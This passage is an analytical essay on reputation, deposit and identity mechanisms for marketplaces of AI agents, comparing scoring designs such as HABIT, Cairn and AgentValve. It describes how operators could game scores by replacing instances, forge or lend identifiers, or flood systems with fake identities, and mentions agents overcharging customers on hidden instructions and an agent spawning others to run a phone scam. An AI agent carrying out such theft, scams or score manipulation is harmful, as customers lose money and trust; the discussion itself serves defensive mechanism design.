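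A marketplace can estimate *k* from the records it already has. If all 2,000 instances are equally reliable, about 243 of them finish 20 tasks without a failure. If *k* is 20, about 460 do, and more instances also have very bad records. The more the records vary beyond what chance would produce, the smaller *k* should be.

Insurance actuaries have long used the same formula in credibility theory. The premium for a driver with two years of history depends mostly on the claims of similar drivers, and the driver's own claims count for more each year. After *n* years, the weight on the driver's own record is *n* / (*n* + *k*), which actuaries call its credibility. *k* is the variance that chance causes in one driver's claims, divided by the variance in true risk between drivers.

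### Adding the operator and the model

A new company's average is uncertain too, so the marketplace can apply the formula one level higher, starting from the average of all operators that use the same model and moving towards the operator's own results. Suppose that average is 0.88 and counts for 50 tasks, a suitable weight if operators typically differ by about 4.5 points. A new operator's instances then start at 0.88. Once the operator has succeeded in 190 of 200 tasks, its new instances start at (44 + 190) / 250, or 0.94. For the bookkeeping company, with 40,000 tasks, the model's average makes almost no difference. However, the marketplace should count those tasks as fewer than 40,000, because copies of one model tend to fail together.

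The model's record becomes useful again when an operator switches models. If the new model has done five percentage points worse than the old one at other operators, the marketplace can lower *m* from 0.90 to 0.85 on the day of the switch, then adjust it as the operator's later results come in.

Computer scientists built trust models of this kind well before language-model agents existed. The survey *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) calls them hierarchical Bayesian models. They use past dealings to estimate how agents in general behave, then use that estimate to judge each particular agent. Teacy, Luck and colleagues designed one of the best developed, HABIT, for software services that deal with strangers, and described it in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* (2012).

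HABIT's lower level describes how one agent has treated one user. Its upper level models patterns across agents and across the people reporting on them. If members of one organisation have behaved alike, HABIT uses their records to predict how a member with no record will behave. It can also correct for a reviewer who always gives three stars where the user would give five, provided the user has enough experience to compare. In simulations, its predictions were up to twice as accurate as those of BLADE, an earlier hierarchical model.

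Teacy and colleagues compare HABIT with a method by Burnett and colleagues that learns stereotypes. The Burnett method finds features that go with good or bad conduct among known agents, such as a qualification or membership of an organisation, and gives a stranger with those features a matching initial score. Teacy and colleagues criticise it for having no general way to combine the stereotype with the stranger's own later record, and for ignoring how much evidence supports the stereotype. The *k* in the formula deals with the first problem. To address the second, *k* should be smaller when the group's average is doubtful.

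Stereotypes work badly when anyone can acquire the right features. If agents whose payments a person checks have good records, a dishonest operator will claim that a person checks its agent's payments too. Honest operators can also suffer for a feature that has nothing to do with their conduct. Chan and colleagues warn that adding information about users to AI systems' identifiers could lead services to unfairly turn some users away.

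### Why replacing a bad instance still pays

The bookkeeping company can shut down the instance that scores 0.70 and start another at 0.90. The old instance's eight extra failures remain in the company's average, but among 40,000 tasks they lower it by only 0.02 of a percentage point. For any value of *k*, a replacement raises the score if the old instance's own success rate was below the starting score.

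The 0.90 may be an accurate prediction. If misleading notes caused the old instance's failures, a new instance without those notes will do better, and customers benefit from knowing that. But the score rises just as much if the old instance was overcharging customers on the company's instructions, and then the new one will probably overcharge them too.

Teacy and colleagues distinguish trust models that try to enforce good behaviour from those that try to predict it, and place HABIT in the second group. HABIT learns how reliable newcomers turn out to be, which they offer as a pragmatic answer to whitewashing. This protects buyers from trusting strangers too much, but an operator with a bad reputation still gains by returning as a newcomer if other newcomers have been more reliable than it was.

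By contrast, Cairn, the system for pooling agents' observations, pulls every short record towards 0.5, whoever runs the agent, according to *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. A single rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only from 0.50 to 0.46. An agent with 20 fresh ratings, 18 of them perfect and two of them zero, scores 0.82. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so if that agent receives no more ratings, Cairn stops recommending it after about 12 days.

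Under Cairn's rule, the bookkeeping company's score would drop from 0.82 to 0.50 each time it replaced a good instance. The company would still gain by replacing an instance that had fallen below 0.50, although Cairn also reports its confidence in each score, and buyers could see that the replacement had no ratings. The rule also makes the forecast less accurate, because it leaves out the 40,000 tasks that would justify starting the company's next instance at 0.90.

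### Full blame and partial credit

A compromise between these two designs counts every instance's failures in full against its operator and keeps them on the operator's record after the instance is gone. A new instance starts with the operator's average if that average is low, but receives only part of the benefit if it is high.

For example, an unknown operator's instances might start at 0.60. If an operator has an average of 0.90, its new instances start at 0.75, halfway between the two. If its average is 0.50, they start at 0.50. The table shows how different starting scores affect the company, with *k* still at 20. The last column gives the average score, over 20 tasks, of instances that succeed 90% of the time.

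| Starting score | Score after 10 successes in 20 | Gain from replacement | Average score of sound instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (full credit) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 (half credit) | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 (no credit) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Half credit removes over a third of the gain from replacing the failing instance and nearly all the gain from replacing sound instances that were unlucky. With full credit, the company improves its score by replacing any instance that fails three or more of 20 tasks, and about 32% of sound instances fail that often. With half credit, replacement improves the score only after six or more failures, which happens to about 1% of sound instances.

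This rule gives honest operators scores that are too low. The company's customers see an average score of 0.79 for work that succeeds 90% of the time, and some will choose a worse competitor whose instances run for longer. The company could keep its instances running for longer too, but regular restarts clear out misleading notes and hidden instructions. An operator can also game the rule by keeping an instance's registered identity and replacing everything behind it.

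The marketplace could give full credit to a replacement when the operator itself reports the fault and compensates the customer. This would make honest repairs less damaging to the operator. The operator would gain little by falsely reporting faults, since the failures would stay on its record.

A more basic objection to partial credit is that it deliberately makes the forecast less accurate. A marketplace that wants buyers to have the best available forecast can leave the score at 0.90 and impose a fine instead.

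### Charging a deposit for serious failures

The marketplace could take the fixed penalty for each serious breach, described earlier, from one deposit that covers all of an operator's instances, so the operator would not recover the money by replacing the instance. Motor insurers do something similar when they keep a claims history under the driver instead of the car, so buying a new car doesn't restore a lost discount.

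*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes deposits of this kind for agents that write and check software, with the size depending on the evidence about the agent. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, and another has completed 30 security audits, of which experts confirmed 85%. A customer wants an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. The first agent's debugging record doesn't count for this job, and it has completed only ten security tasks, which were checked by automated scanners. The marketplace would either refuse that agent or demand a larger deposit from it. The design is untested, and it attaches the deposit to the agent. A company with thousands of short-lived instances would need to post one deposit for all of them.

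Deposits tie up money. If a $50,000 deposit costs an operator 8% a year, or $4,000, that comes to 10 cents per task for an operator with 40,000 tasks a year and $10 per task for one with 400. Deposits in proportion to turnover would be fairer, but a small operator may still be able to steal a large sum on one job.

Mistaken charges add to the cost. If the marketplace wrongly treats one in 1,000 ordinary failures as theft and deducts $1,000 each time, the bookkeeping company, with 4,000 failures, would lose another $4,000.

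Competitors could also pose as customers and invent thefts. If the marketplace pays the forfeited deposit to whoever complains, it rewards false complaints, but if it keeps the money, it profits from upholding complaints. A small fee for each complaint, like the one in the simulated market with $8 deposits, discourages frivolous complaints but also victims of small thefts. A dishonest operator would probably do best to disguise its thefts as ordinary errors, such as an odd $50 charge, because operators don't forfeit the deposit for those.

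### Capping the money at risk

A deposit that deters one theft may not deter 2,000 thefts at once. If each of the company's 2,000 instances is handling a $500 invoice, one line in their shared instructions could divert $1 million, but the company would forfeit only $50,000.

The marketplace can prevent this by capping the total amount that all of an operator's instances handle at once. A sensible cap is the amount the operator would lose if it were caught stealing everything, since theft would then bring no net gain. If the company has a deposit of $50,000 and a reputation worth $200,000 in future profit, the cap would be $250,000. If the marketplace expects to trace only half of such thefts to the operator, the cap should be $125,000.

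A cap on unconfirmed payments slows down an honest company. If customers take two days to confirm each payment, a cap of $250,000 allows 250 invoices a day at $500 each, so a company with 40,000 invoices needs 160 days to get through them. If customers take ten days, it needs more than two years. An operator therefore benefits when customers confirm quickly, and it may press them to confirm before they have checked the work.

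The cap should also depend on whether anyone can undo the harm. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as sending money or deleting a database, need stricter limits on an agent's authority than drafting an email does. A payment that the bank can reverse for a week could count toward the cap at only part of its value.

A thief can stay under any cap by stealing a little at a time, so the cap limits the damage from one attack but not the total over a year. The cap also counts only money, so an instance that reads bank details while checking a $20 invoice uses up $20 of it, whatever the details are worth to a criminal. An operator that splits into shell companies gets a separate cap for each, though each shell starts without a good reputation, so its cap should be small.

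### Probation for new operators

All these rules are weakest for new operators, who have no record to lose. Chishti and colleagues suggest requiring higher deposits from new agents, restricting them to tasks in a sealed-off test environment, or letting them prove themselves on demonstration tasks. They leave open how strict these measures should be.

Like Friedman and Resnick's dues, probation works better when it applies to the operator, which has to go through it only once. If a new operator must do its first 100 tasks at half the usual $10 fee, the bookkeeping company loses $500.

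A hundred tasks are enough to find most incompetent operators. If failures are independent and the marketplace rejects anyone with 18 or more, it turns away about 1% of operators that fail 10% of the time and accepts about 0.2% of those that fail 30% of the time.

Thieves are harder to find, because they can behave well until the probation ends. They can also steal on the first day, before they have lost much in reduced fees. The marketplace therefore needs an upfront deposit at least as large as what a newcomer can steal. With a $500 deposit, for instance, a new operator could have ten tasks open at a time, each involving no more than $50.

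A more organised cheat could put several companies through probation and save them for later, or buy a company that has already passed. The cap should therefore rise gradually as the operator does more honest business, instead of jumping to its full level after the hundredth task, and a company that changes owner should repeat part of its probation.

Marketplaces also have to avoid being so strict that they stop getting new evidence about agents. In a simulation of Cairn, some agents always gave wrong answers, and the system had to identify them from other agents' ratings. The designers measured success on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of these agents the system found with how many of its accusations were correct. The system scored 1.00 when users chose agents at random and 0.94 when they favoured agents with high scores. It scored 0.07 when users dealt only with agents above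 a minimum score and confidence, because hardly anyone tried the others and so no new evidence came in. Marketplaces can keep collecting evidence by giving doubtful operators a few small, closely checked jobs, which also let newcomers show that they deserve a better reputation.

### Linking an instance to its operator

None of these remedies works unless the marketplace knows which operator is behind each instance. Otherwise it has nobody to charge, and an operator can get around a per-operator cap by using several names.

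Chan and colleagues' identifiers are one way to link records at different levels. Each has two parts, one for the AI system and one for the particular instance. To group two products run by the same company, a service would also need the company's name, which Chan and colleagues treat as optional. The name would have to be compulsory if the service were to score operators.

Identifiers can also record where an instance came from. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts several others, some with different providers, to make the calls. Each calling agent's identifier links to the original agent. When victims complain, investigators can follow these links to the original agent and the user who started it. The same links would let a marketplace see that an instance with a clean record had replaced one with a bad record.

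A link is reliable only if nobody can forge it. An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the service, but encrypted connections prevent this. It could also invent an identifier in another company's name, though digital signatures make this difficult. Finally, it could attach a genuine identifier, such as the bookkeeping company's, to its own agent, and the company could then have to pay for that agent's failures from its deposit. To prevent this, the provider has to bind the identifier cryptographically to what the instance sends.

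Even sound cryptography leaves gaps. A user can break the link between two instances by manually copying text from the old one into the new one. An operator can lend its identifier to someone else, though this risks its reputation. People who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue an identifier. And a correct link to a shell company doesn't reveal who controls the company.

Honest users lose some privacy because of the link. Services could share data to track an identifier across sites, as advertisers do with cookies, and a government could force providers to reveal who is behind it. Chan and colleagues therefore want identifiers mainly where agents can do real harm, such as in large payments or contact with strangers. The marketplace could also withhold the operator's name and show customers only that the instance belongs to an operator with a certain score and deposit.

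Whether anyone can require a link depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. A company can link all its own instances from its logs. A marketplace can require a verified operator for each agent that joins. Nobody can impose that requirement on everyone on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure still missing.

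### What is possible without a link

A service that doesn't know who runs an agent can still limit what the agent does. Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down agents without identifiers instead of shutting them out. Buyers can also withhold payment until they have checked the work. This protects them whether or not they know the operator, but only if they can check the work quickly and the agent can't access their money in the meantime.

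Scores can also protect buyers from strangers if every new name starts at the average success rate of earlier newcomers, as in HABIT. Suppose that each year honest newcomers create 1,000 names with a success rate of 90%, and returning cheats create 250 with a success rate of 40%. New names then start at 0.80. If the cheats create 1,000 names instead, the starting score falls to 0.65, which makes a new name less attractive to them but lowers honest newcomers' scores by the same amount. Another early proposal, which Teacy and colleagues attribute to Zacharia and colleagues, gives every newcomer the lowest possible rating. This removes the reward for whitewashing but is the harshest option for honest newcomers.

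Ratings become unreliable when nobody can tell reviewers apart. In Cairn's simulations, agents that gave everyone else a zero did little harm while they were a clear minority, but as they approached half of all raters, the system gave nearly all the honest agents bad reputations. Anyone who can create reviewers for free can always add enough to reach half.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting payments instead of averaging reviews. Each participant trusts certain others up to a fixed amount. A buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of such trust, and the payment uses up part of the limit on every link until the buyer reports how the job went. The system restores the limits after a good or neutral report, but a bad report makes the reduction permanent.

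Suppose two honest participants each trust a dishonest seller with up to $10, and nobody else does. Honest buyers can then have at most $20 at risk with the seller at any time. The seller can create 10,000 more identities that claim to trust one another with $1,000 each, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through one of the two original trust links. The $20 limit therefore holds even if nobody can tell that the identities belong to one operator.

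Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 false identities, and the amount at risk didn't rise. Under two simpler rules, one adding up positive reviews and the other the value of reviewed trade, 10,000 identities could put 10,000 times as much at risk as one.

New sellers join by paying a nonrefundable fee, and one of the participants that everyone trusts from the start then trusts them with the same amount. A thief who pays $20 to join can therefore steal no more than $20 through that link. The limits then grow with honest trade, since a buyer who reports a good $500 job trusts the seller with $500 more. AgentValve has its own version of full blame and partial credit, because a bad report reduces trust along the whole chain while a good one adds trust only between that buyer and seller.

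The main drawback for honest participants is that many payments can't go through. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments. With the most generous settings, 50 succeeded, and 44 were impossible by any route because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. In artificial networks where everyone trusted six others, nearly all payments succeeded, so the problem may shrink as a market grows. Network fees are about 4 to 21 cents for a payment between parties that trust each other directly, which is a lot for a job worth a few cents.

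Dishonest buyers can also attack the system by paying honest sellers, collecting the resulting trust, and then filing false bad reports to destroy trust between honest participants. If chains can have up to ten links, $100 in payments can destroy at most $900 of trust. The attack may cost less than $100, because a refund doesn't cancel the trust that the payment created. A buyer that delays its report can keep part of other people's limits unavailable until the deadline.

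The deadline is another weakness, because AgentValve treats silence as a neutral report and restores the limits once the deadline passes. A customer who discovers a duplicate payment at the end of the month may be too late to report it, and the same seller can then take the same amount again.
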